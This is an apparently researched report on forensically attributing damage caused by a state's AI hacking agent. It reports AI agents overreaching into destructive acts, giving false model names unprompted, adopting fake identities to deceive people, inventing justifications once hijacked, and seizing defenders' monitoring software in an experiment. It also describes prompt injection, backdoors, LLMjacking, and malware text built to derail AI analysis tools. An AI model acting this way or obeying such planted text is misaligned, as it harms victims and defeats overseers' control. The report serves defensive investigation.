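A backdoor in a program leaves very different evidence from one in a model's weights. Forensic analysts can compare a suspicious program with the publisher's clean copy, read the added code and look for connections to an outside controller. A model's weights are billions of numbers, with no instructions that analysts can read. Analysts can still compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the developer's. A mismatch shows that the file changed after release, but a match doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the training data may have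 been poisoned. The developer may not have kept that data, and the poisoned web pages may have gone offline years ago.

The weights don't degrade over time, so this evidence can outlast any log. But it is lost when the operator deletes or replaces the model, and State A could plausibly say that it did so for safety. State B should therefore ask early for an exact copy of the model and its software. The trigger is easier to lose because it may exist only in the agent's context and in whatever the agent was reading.

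The third party's control over the choice of target also depends on the kind of backdoor. Someone who poisons a model must choose the behaviour long in advance and can't be sure who will use the model. In theory, State C could still direct the attack by planting the trigger in the network it wanted the agent to attack. A software backdoor that gives live control of the agent's machine is much more flexible, because State C can wait until State A has installed the software and then choose a target.

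### Stolen access

An attacker can steal access with only a working password, key or machine, without changing the model or its software. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack agent that ran on stolen access to other people's models, a practice known as LLMjacking.

Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people looking for models to use or trying stolen keys. One group sent its agent's entire working prompt, which contained instructions to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The prompt came with about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy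 carried out none of these instructions, so Symantec learned how the agent was supposed to work but not how often it succeeded.

According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the stolen model plans the attack while the attackers' own modules scan and break into separate victims. An investigator attributing the attack can therefore reach the machines the attackers used by tracing the connections, but tracing the model's decisions leads to the model's owner, who is innocent.

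Suppose State C had done this to State A. Tracing the model account would lead to State A, but the attack on the port would come from State C's machines and use State C's tools. State B could notice the mismatch. To make the whole operation look like State A's, State C would also have to take over State A's attack servers and tools, which is much harder than stealing a model. The Symantec case is good evidence that criminals steal models to run agents, but it is not an example of anyone taking over another operator's complete hacking agent.

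The owner of a stolen model may have unusually good evidence of what the thief wanted. The tool that Sysdig captured in June sent its full instructions with every request, so the company could watch the tool's author add and rewrite stages over an eight-hour session. Clark links four sessions from different addresses to one user because they shared instructions, practice targets and a type of home internet connection in India. All the targets were on private networks, and Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose.

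Sysdig was watching for such activity, but most owners aren't. The tool's user had found a server running Ollama, a program that by default lets anyone who can reach it use the model without a password. Researchers have counted roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet. Clark notes that an owner would see heavier computer use and an open port, but no sign of a multi-stage attack. There is also no invoice to examine afterwards, and no login record if nobody had to log in.

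Where accounts do exist, the best traces are the orders themselves and records of logins and newly created keys. Login records may show that somebody used an officer's account from an unfamiliar machine while the officer was asleep. In an ordinary company, that would be strong evidence that the account was stolen. A cyber command's staff may routinely hide their location, so State B should give a strange address less weight there. The intruder may also destroy local records. A separate request to Symantec's decoy carried a script that would have installed mining software and then erased logs. An outside provider's login records are safer from the intruder but last only as long as the provider keeps them.

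A third party can sometimes control an agent without the operator's password. Over two weeks, Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers talk to their agents by chat and email. Some agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, and it was also possible to pose as an owner. The operator's password records would then look normal. Investigators would have to check the account behind each message, because the displayed name is weak evidence of who sent it.

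A third party has the most freedom to choose a target when it steals access to the whole agent. State C could then name the port in State B as the target, just as it could name any other.

### Tests, real cases and conjecture

Criminals have begun to use prompt injection. SmarterArticles cites Check Point's finding that detections of instructions hidden in outside material rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. These detections may include many failed attempts that did no harm. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents. Attackers have also tampered with agent software and stolen access to models, but the evidence for poisoning a large model through its training data comes from experiments.

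There is no public case of one state hijacking another state's offensive AI agent. States do have a motive, since they have taken over each other's hacking operations before, as when hackers tied to Russia used an Iranian group's tools and servers. A successful hijacking might also stay secret, because neither state would gain much from announcing it. Still, State A is asking State B to believe, without a public precedent, that State C discovered a secret agent, found a way to influence it and did so while the agent could reach the port. Each step is possible, and State A should be able to explain how State C managed it.

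The evidence that State B should ask for depends on which route State A alleges.

| Route | Main traces | Who may hold them | How they disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text | The page or file, the agent's context, and the tool calls that followed | The page's host, the victim, the operator, the model company | The third party edits the page; the session ends; logs expire |
| Poisoned memory | The false entry and earlier versions of the memory file | The operator | The agent or an intruder rewrites the file |
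| Changed tool description | The description the agent received that day | The tool's supplier, the operator, the model company | The supplier restores the harmless version |
| Poisoned training data or altered weights | The weights, their hash, the training data and the trigger | The developer, the operator, the host of the poisoned pages | The operator replaces the model; the developer discards the data |
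| Tampered software | The added code, installation records and connections to a controller | The operator, the software registry, network companies | An update or reinstallation overwrites the program |
| Stolen access | Logins, new keys, bills and the orders given | The operator, the model company, the cloud company | The intruder erases local logs; providers delete old records |

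## Testing whether the operation was intended

If State A gives State B the agent's log and a copy of the model and its software, State B's investigators can test the five explanations: an intended operation, prompt injection, a backdoor, stolen access and overreach. They should begin with the tests that need only the log, because they can use the results to decide what to look for in the copy. They are trying to find out whether State A intended the damage. Chocron and colleagues make the same distinction between intended and unintended harm, and they keep it separate from how bad the harm was and who is accountable for it.

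How much the tests can prove depends on the investigator's access to the AI system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has its own logs and settings, which support only a medium-confidence finding. A regulator who sees only the assistant's output can't tell whether the fault was in the model or in something it read. State B starts with the same limited access as the regulator, and State A decides whether to give it more.

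### Find the source of each instruction

Investigators start from the damaging command and work backwards through the log to whatever prompted it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes how to do this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Gruber and Hilgert gave an agent a series of tasks, copied its disk after each one and compared the copies to see which files had changed. OpenClaw's session records contained the messages, the model's written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. An investigator can often use these records to trace an action back to a request. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those the user directly ordered, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous order, those it began on its own, and those nobody can classify.

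When an OpenClaw agent passes part of its job to a helper agent, the helper's record labels the order as coming from a "user", although no human wrote it. If a tool call appears in the software's running log but not in the session record, somebody may have edited the record.

If the order to damage the port came through an officer's session, an intended operation or stolen access is more likely, and the login records may show which it was. If the order was inside a web page or file, prompt injection is more likely. If the log contains no order, overreach and a backdoor become more likely, though an officer may have given the order by a route the log doesn't cover.

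An agent can read thousands of pages in one operation, so investigators need help finding a hidden instruction. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a suspect text where the meaning shifts and uses a trained detector to find the pieces that contain injected instructions. It then searches for nearby material that fits badly with the rest. This method works without access to the model the agent used.

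Another approach works back from what the agent did to the text that influenced it. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) use attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier word affects the model's next one. They score each text in the model's context by its few most heavily weighted words. They repeat this on random selections of the texts, because several hostile texts can otherwise split the attention between them. On a set of question-answering tasks, they found 95% of the malicious texts, and 95% of the texts they flagged were malicious. The best earlier method scored 80% on both measures and took more than ten times as long. Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model if investigators can't get the original, but the result then shows which text influenced the substitute, not necessarily the original.

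Wang and colleagues advise against relying on the simpler method of asking the model which text it followed, because an injected instruction can also tell the model to cite the wrong source.

### Find where the goal changed

The decision to take a harmful action usually comes before the command that does the damage. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a customer-service agent reads a hidden instruction to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay, and carries out that decision in the next step. AI models are poor at finding the faulty step from a transcript, and Shah cites a best result of about 14% on a standard benchmark.

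In Shah's method, the investigator reruns the agent instead. For each step *k*, they keep everything before it as recorded, have the same model make that decision again and let the agent continue to the end. They repeat this many times and compare how often the bad outcome occurs with the original run, in which it certainly occurred. Redoing an early step also redoes every later decision, so even irrelevant early steps appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes how often the outcome occurs by more than chance would explain, and calls it the point of commitment. If redoing step 40 prevents the damage in 70 of 100 reruns, but redoing any later step never does, step 40 is the point of commitment.

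This test can miss a very effective injection. If the agent obeys the hostile text every time, rerunning the decision after it has read the text won't change the outcome. The point of commitment will then fall earlier, perhaps at the harmless decision to open a file. Investigators should therefore look at everything the agent took in shortly before and after that point.

Shah also uses a method from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide responsibility between steps. In a simulated case that went wrong only if two steps both failed, the method gave them similar scores, 0.44 and 0.45. Dividing responsibility this way could help if State A's officers ordered a brief disruption and the agent then wrecked the system. But Shah checked the methods against known answers only in simulations, and the demonstrations used imitation tools that had no effect on real machines.

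A change in the agent's goal just after it read outside text is evidence of prompt injection. A change just after a message from the operator's account points to an intended operation or stolen access. Overreach is more likely if the agent turned destructive after meeting an obstacle, such as a failed login. A sudden change after the agent read something that contained no instruction would fit a backdoor. If the agent was trying to damage the port from the beginning, State A's claim that an espionage task was hijacked is false, unless somebody else was giving the orders all along.

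The agent's written reasoning can suggest where to look, but investigators shouldn't treat it as a reliable account of why the agent acted. Gruber and Hilgert cite studies in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers, and commercial developers increasingly release only summaries of the reasoning. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that a hijacked model may also invent a justification for what it has done.

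### Replay the agent with and without the text

Investigators can test whether the outside text mattered by rerunning the agent on an isolated copy of the port's system, with the text in some runs and without it in others. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes how to keep such a comparison fair. Replay software restarts the agent with its original task and settings. Whenever the agent calls its model or a tool, the software supplies the recorded result instead of a new one, and it stops if the call doesn't match the record. At a chosen point, the investigator makes one change, and everything from there on runs live.

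Suppose the agent damages the system in 45 of 50 runs with the text and 2 of 50 without it. The text can evidently redirect this agent, which supports prompt injection. If the figures are 45 and 44, the text made almost no difference. The investigators should then look for a harmful order in the agent's instructions, which would suggest an intended operation or stolen access. If they find none, the main candidates are overreach and a backdoor triggered by something else. If the damage almost never happens in either set of runs, the investigators are probably missing something the agent had, such as an order that an intruder gave and then erased.

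The usual way to measure a text's influence is to remove it and see how the model's output changes, a method *CausalArmor* (2026) calls leave-one-out. This can fail if State C put the same instruction on many pages, because removing one copy leaves the others. Removing a text can also delete facts the agent needed for its ordinary work.

He and colleagues address the loss of facts by rewriting the outside text so that it keeps its information but loses its force as a command. They then check whether the agent still makes the same tool call. The agent should repeat a call that follows from the user's request, but not one that an injection caused. They built this as a live defence, and no fixed attack succeeded in their tests on four models. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user tells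 the agent to do whatever an outside file says. If State A's officers had given such an order, the test could not separate their wishes from those of whoever edited the file.

A more basic problem with treating influence as proof of hijacking is that an action the user authorised can also depend on outside information. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look up the number, so outside information shapes the payment, but the user still chose Alice. In 24 matched cases, they kept the action the same but had a legitimate tool supply a required detail like this instead of the user. In all 24, this change made the action look more like an attack on a leave-one-out score. On average, the score moved further than when they changed the action to one the user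 had not authorised.

On matched cases, the AttriGuard defence blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. That gap could be chance, but the defence plainly did not separate the two groups. A spying agent has to learn the names of machines from the network it is spying on. If the outside text supplied only the name of the port's scheduling server, it influenced the damage but did not contain an order to cause it. Investigators have to compare the instructions in the text with the officers' instructions.

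A successful replay also can't show who wrote the text. If State A ordered the damage and forged the text afterwards, it could have tried several versions on its own agent and kept one that worked. Replay is therefore better at disproving State A's story than at confirming it.

Random variation makes the results harder to interpret. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice, even after holding constant everything they could control. Given the same request for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file. They attribute the variation to chance in the model's choices, small differences in the context the software assembles, and changing responses from outside services. OpenClaw also doesn't save the exact context the model received, so investigators may have to rebuild it from files that have since changed.

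A hosted model's output can vary for the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the company's computers process many customers' requests together. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed produced exactly the same output each time. If State A's cyber command ran its own model, replay may be easier than with a commercial service. Investigators should still report how often the replayed actions matched the recorded ones. An operator can also exploit the randomness by blaming a failed replay on chance.

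All of this assumes that State B is testing the same model the agent used. A company may update or retire a model between the attack and the investigation without telling anybody. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a dated, verifiable link between each action and the exact version that produced it, but few investigators will have one. State B can at least test its copy on the undisputed part of the log, in which the agent was only spying. If the copy behaves quite differently from the agent there, State B shouldn't trust what the copy does on the later, disputed part.

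### Search the model for triggers

Investigators have good reason to look for a backdoor if the agent turned destructive after reading something harmless, or if it still does damage when they remove the suspected injection. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on models memorising some of their training data. When given certain formatting symbols, a backdoored model tends to repeat pieces of the data used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger.

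The scanner collects these pieces, extracts recurring phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much more predictable. Part of a trigger often works too, so investigators don't have to guess it exactly. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.

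The scanner needs the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when the task was writing insecure code, where responses vary more, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models. An agent that wrecks a port would have to adapt its commands to the machines it found, so its output would vary at least as much.

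*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for a hidden behaviour's trigger without relying on memorised data. The researchers train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for the largest differences. This tends to reveal subjects close to the trigger, which gives investigators somewhere to search.

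They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored each ranking, with 1 being perfect. For one backdoored model the score was 0.91, against 0.31 for a random order. For a copy of Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment it was only 0.40, against 0.17. In a backdoored model they had trained themselves, they found only weak signs of the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on.

State B has an advantage over somebody checking a model before use, because the log may contain the trigger. Investigators can feed the recorded material to the model and watch its internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites detectors that recognised when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Given a random bad case and a random ordinary one, they rated the bad case higher more than 99% of the time. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting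 Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, compared the answers of a single 8-billion-parameter model with normal ones. Their method was 92.5% accurate and raised no false alarms, but it missed 15% of the backdoor cases. These are good results, but researchers built the backdoors for study, and a state could design one to defeat the published detectors.

Recognising a trigger doesn't establish that it caused the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when they met a trigger. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of those patterns didn't control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped the switch. In the port case, investigators should check whether the damage stops when they remove the suspected trigger or suppress the pattern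 it activates.

Finding a trigger is strong evidence for a backdoor, though not for who planted it. If a search finds nothing, the backdoor explanation is only slightly weaker, because the search may have missed the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other work in which it was further training of the model.

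Such searches also have a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. One of their methods can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a hidden valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. Someone who can only send the model inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference.

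That proof doesn't cover an investigator who can inspect the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result that does, but only for certain simple networks. The attacker uses the proper data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering, even given the weights and training data. This result may not extend to the large language model in State A's agent, but State B still can't certify that model as clean.

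If the log has kept the input that activated the backdoor, investigators can replay it and see the effect. They may still struggle to show that somebody planted the weakness, because ordinary classifiers also make mistakes on slightly altered inputs. A single input that activates a backdoor can look just like one of those.

### Compare the act with State A's orders, interests and conduct

If State A refuses to hand over anything, State B can still compare the damage with what it knows about State A. Standing permission to change industrial systems would suggest that State A had more than espionage in mind, and so would disk-wiping software. An intended operation also becomes more likely if the damage required knowledge of the port that only State A's officers had, or if the port failed just as State A's navy began a blockade.

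Damage that harmed State A's interests is evidence against an intended operation. When the agent crippled the port, it exposed itself and State A lost a source of intelligence, although a government may give up a source for a larger gain. The damage fits hijacking and overreach about equally well. To distinguish them, investigators can ask whether the damage was a by-product of the spying task, such as deleting records to avoid detection, or served a separate purpose. A purpose that benefited State C would support hijacking, but other states may have benefited too.

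State A's conduct afterwards can be more revealing. A cyber command that believed an outsider controlled its agent would stop it, replace its keys and check its other agents for the same problem. If it believed the agent had overreached on its own, it would probably stop the agent and tighten its limits, but not look for an intruder. If it left the agent running and used the disruption to press State B for concessions, a claim of hijacking would be hard to believe. Investigators should give more weight to burdensome actions that State A took before anyone accused it than to later statements, which a guilty state could easily make too.

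### Protect the investigators' own AI tools

Few teams can read all this material by hand, so many will use AI tools, as Hugging Face did. Attackers have responded by putting text in malware to mislead these tools. Check Point Research described an early prototype in 2025, and state-linked groups were using the technique by 2026.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines a program that steals passwords and browser data from Mac computers. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks, exhausted memory and failed operations. Their formatting imitates how an analysis tool separates its own instructions from the file it is examining. An AI model that treated the messages as real might abandon its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

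*Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a cruder trick. The security company ESET found a malicious script, used against a target in Ukraine, containing a comment that asks for help making a nuclear weapon. The comment is meant to trigger an AI model's safety rules so that the model stops before it reaches the harmful code. It has no effect when the script runs. Similar text appeared in Python packages in June.

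These texts are meant to stop an analysis. The reports describe how the texts are designed but don't measure how often they succeed. An attacker could use the same method more subtly, to make a tool skip certain log entries or blame State C. The suspicious text in State A's log poses a similar risk to any AI tool that reads it.

SentinelLABS advises treating everything in a sample as hostile input and being prepared to keep it away from the model. Investigators should first extract text and build the timeline with ordinary programs. Any AI tool they use should work on a copy, with no internet access, no passwords and no ability to change the evidence. They should count how many log entries the tool processed. If it refuses or stops without explanation, they should look more closely at that part of the file. A person should read every passage on which the conclusion depends. Investigators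 can also add a few entries of their own to a working copy and check whether the tool reports them.

### Weigh the results together

None of the tests is decisive, so State B needs a way to combine their results. Bayes' rule starts with a prior, the probability of each explanation before the new evidence. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true, and then scales the products so that they add up to one:

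P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) ÷ the sum of these products for all explanations

This illustrative calculation uses invented inputs and counts prompt injection, backdoors and stolen access as hijacking. The evidence is an instruction to damage the port, which appears in the log shortly before the agent's goal changed. The likelihood of finding such an instruction is set at 0.6 if the agent was hijacked, rather than 1, because a backdoor or stolen password may leave no such text. It is set at 0.05 under the other explanations because such an instruction would seldom be there by accident.

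| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 16% |
| Hijacked | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 75% |
| Overreach | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 9% |

On these figures, finding the text turns hijacking from the least likely explanation into by far the most likely. But State A held the log and could have forged the text, so the chance of finding it if the operation was intended is much higher than 0.05, say 0.4.

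| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 60% |
| Hijacked | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 36% |
| Overreach | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 4% |

The same text now leaves an intended operation as the most likely explanation. With these priors, an intended operation and a hijacking are equally probable when the likelihood of the text under an intended operation is 0.24. State B's conclusion therefore depends largely on how readily it thinks State A would forge its own log. A government embarrassed by an agent that overreached might also forge a text. If the likelihood under overreach is also set to 0.4, the probabilities are about 45% for an intended operation and 27% each for hijacking and overreach.

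The result also depends on the priors. An analyst might lower the prior for hijacking to 0.1 because there is no public precedent, and raise the prior for an intended operation to 0.6. The probability of hijacking would then be 57% if State A could not have planted the text, and 19% if it could. Two analysts could disagree this much without disputing any of the forensic findings, so they should publish their assumptions along with their conclusion.

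Analysts can add further evidence to the same calculation, but only if they account for connections between the pieces. A successful replay, for example, should barely change the result. If State A forged the text, it would have chosen one that worked, so the replay would probably succeed whether or not the agent was hijacked. State B would learn much more from a copy of the text dated before the damage and stored on an outside server that State A could not have altered.

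## False flags and false claims of hijacking

State A may have forged its log to support a false claim of hijacking, but other governments also have reasons to mislead State B. State C might have run a false flag operation with its own agent, or hijacked State A's agent so that State B would blame State A.

| Deception | What is genuine | What is false | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking a rival's agent to have the rival blamed | The rival's agent, tools and servers | The impression that the rival wanted the attack | Connections to the rival's servers, or the account that planted a text |
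| Running an agent in a rival's style | The attack | The clues that point to the rival | Clues that don't fit together |
| Attacking and then claiming a hijacking | The operator's agent and its orders | The outsider's supposed influence | Records outside the operator's control, and its conduct after the attack |

These deceptions can reinforce one another. When investigators expose a false claim of hijacking, other governments become less willing to believe the next operator that makes one, even if its agent really was hijacked. That makes it easier to frame a rival by hijacking its agent. A proven hijacking, in turn, makes later false claims more believable.

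### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. One part of it wiped files in much the same way as programs from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. A stronger clue was that the file's Rich header, a hidden block of data in which Microsoft's software records the tools used to build a program, was identical to that of an earlier Lazarus file. *The Olympic False Flag*, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes how the company's researchers at first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. They looked again because the motive and some of the methods they found at the site in South Korea didn't fit.

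Kaspersky's analysts reported on Securelist, the company's research site, that the header was forged. It described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the file referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when those tools came out, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010. Somebody must have copied the header from the Lazarus file. The analysts also found another copy of the malware with a genuine header. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built that copy less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. The analysts think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

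Exposing the forgery cleared Lazarus but didn't identify the attacker. Britain didn't publicly blame Russia until 19 October 2020, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case page from a NATO-accredited research centre. A false flag can still help the attacker after it is exposed. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) notes that such tricks can undermine confidence in what security researchers say.

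AI agents could make this kind of forgery harder to catch. The 2018 attackers copied one feature onto a program that didn't match it. An agent could build the whole program with the right older tools and compare the result with a genuine sample before using it. Investigators can still do what Kaspersky did and check a striking clue against duller features that a forger might have overlooked. In the port case, they could check whether the suspicious text appears in the format that State A's software used on that date.

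### Turla and the Iranian hackers

The case of Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia, is a closer precedent for hijacking. On 21 October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US National Security Agency (NSA) jointly described how Turla had used Iranian hackers' tools and servers, in the NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) and a matching NSA advisory (2019). The NCSC had written about two of the tools, Neuron and Nautilus, in late 2017 and early 2018, and further analysis showed that they were very likely Iranian. The Iranian hackers were "almost certainly not aware" that Turla was using their tools.

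Analysts worked this out by comparing many victims. On some computers, a tool had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and servers associated with Turla had later connected to the same copy. The tools accepted only commands encrypted with the right keys, so Turla must have had those keys. Analysts also recovered Turla's log of a scan of more than 3,500 internet addresses for one type of Iranian backdoor, with promising results marked "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!". The Iranian operators would have had little need to search for their own backdoors, so the scan suggested an outsider who knew the tool well but didn't know where its owners had installed it.

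Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's systems. It took lists of victims, passwords, the code for building the tools, and keystroke records that showed the Iranian hackers at work. It also used one of the Iranian group's control panels to send its own software to the group's victims.

The attacks looked Iranian, and the investigation took two years, as Computer Weekly reported. But the NSA describes Turla's aim as gathering intelligence and doesn't say that Turla wanted Iran to take the blame, so the false trail may have been only a convenient side effect.

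State A could fairly cite this case, which shows that one state's hackers can take over part of another's operation for a long time without the owners noticing. A truthful denial from the Iranian hackers would probably have convinced nobody. But the case also shows what evidence a real takeover can leave. If State C stole access to State A's systems, investigators might find connections from State C's servers, or signs that State C had searched for State A's agents elsewhere.

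Prompt injection might leave neither, but State C might have left the same hostile text in other networks where it hoped State A's agents would read it. State B can't find those copies by examining one port, so it should ask other governments and security companies to search for the text.

### How well agents can imitate a group

Some policy researchers have suggested that highly autonomous hacking agents could imitate another group's language, working hours and methods, though they call this speculative. Language and working hours are easy to imitate, because a current model can write comments in Korean and an ordinary scheduling program can keep an agent to office hours in Pyongyang. Methods are harder to copy, and the closest experiment had mixed results.

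In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 imitate three Russian state hacking groups, one Chinese and one North Korean. Each agent's instructions came from its group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their techniques. The agents attacked two practice networks, each with an AI defender. On the network modelled on a company, where the agents got furthest, the share of their techniques that appeared in the assigned group's profile ranged from 55% for North Korea's Lazarus to 80% for Russia's APT29.

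Balassone and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that false flags become "trivially accessible" to anyone with a suitable model. They counted how many of an agent's techniques were in one group's profile, but didn't test whether an analyst would pick that group over the other four. Every persona began by scanning networks and guessing passwords, which many groups do. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software, a technique that wasn't in any of the profiles. The agents used at most about a third of the techniques in their group's profile that the practice network allowed.

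They also used no custom malware or encrypted control channels, and did not try to destroy forensic evidence. Analysts rely heavily on these features to recognise a group, and the Olympic Destroyer forgery was inside custom malware. So the agents could probably fool someone who attributes attacks by checking techniques against a list, but a careful analyst would notice how much was missing. A state could improve on this experiment by giving its agent real samples of a rival's malware and renting servers from the companies the rival uses.

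### Copying a person's writing

Personal writing style matters if an operation includes phishing emails or if investigators recover an officer's orders. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people. Forensic methods for checking authorship rejected the imitations. Some did so more accurately than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because the model's vocabulary was more varied.

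In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six newer models on imitating product reviews by 100 authors. Five of the models passed as the target author at most 2.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. It reused about 700 sentences word for word under each of two prompts, while separate sets of reviews by the same human authors had 58 exact matches. People who wrote consistently were easier to imitate.

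Both studies tested simple prompting, which an ordinary fraudster might use. A state with a large collection of intercepted messages could train a model on the target's writing, which neither study tried. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier work in which more elaborate attacks using open models succeeded in up to 78% of impersonations. State B shouldn't treat an officer's apparent writing style as proof that the officer wrote an order.

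Programmers have personal styles too. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to disguise who had written a program, and found it difficult to keep the altered code working. Those models are now old, so this is probably easier today. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) instead tested how well language models match code to its author. Neither approach helps much if an AI model wrote all the code.

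### Recognising the model behind an agent

An agent told to hide which model it uses may still reveal the model through its writing. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that offered attackers passwords and keys after they wrote short work notes, such as an entry in an operator's log. A program then compared the wording with samples from known models. The researchers told agents running on six models to give a false model name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. The program still identified the right model from their writing in 77% of runs. Across a larger set of 15 models, it was right only about half the time using writing alone.

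In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) had much less success identifying models by writing style. When they told models to pose as GPT-4o, a style classifier was right only 29.6% of the time. One likely reason is that their agents mostly filled in rigid fields, whereas Pasquini and colleagues made theirs write prose. Zhao and colleagues did better by asking an agent to copy awkward strings of characters into a tool. Models split text into different pieces, so they make different mistakes, and they also differ in how they correct them. These patterns identified the model 96% of the time. But this method requires the investigator to give the agent instructions, which State B can do only if State A hands over a copy of the agent.

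These methods could expose State C if it had imitated State A with the wrong model. They would be less useful if State A's agent ran on a popular model that State C could use too. They can't detect a hijacking, because a hijacked agent still runs on its operator's model.

A false identity doesn't show that the operator wanted to deceive anyone, either. In the main tests by Pasquini and colleagues, agents gave at least one false model name in 32% of runs, though nobody had told them to lie. Often they used the name of an older, well-known model to get past a form. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that, in August 2026, a British government agency said models from two leading AI firms had adopted fake identities on their own to deceive people during cyberattacks. An agent might therefore pose as another country's hackers because it expects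 the disguise to help with its task, and this overreach would look like a false flag to investigators.

### When a staged hijacking pays

A false claim of hijacking doesn't require anyone to imitate State A, because the agent really is State A's. State A only has to invent an outside hijacker. It could add a hostile text to the agent's log after the attack, but that would risk the kind of mismatch that exposed the false flag in Olympic Destroyer.

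A more careful State A would post the text on an outside website beforehand, through an account that seems to belong to State C, and then send the agent to read it. The log would be genuine, the website would have a copy dated before the damage, and a replay would also appear to confirm the hijacking. An early outside copy therefore shows that State A didn't invent the text afterwards, but not that State C wrote it.

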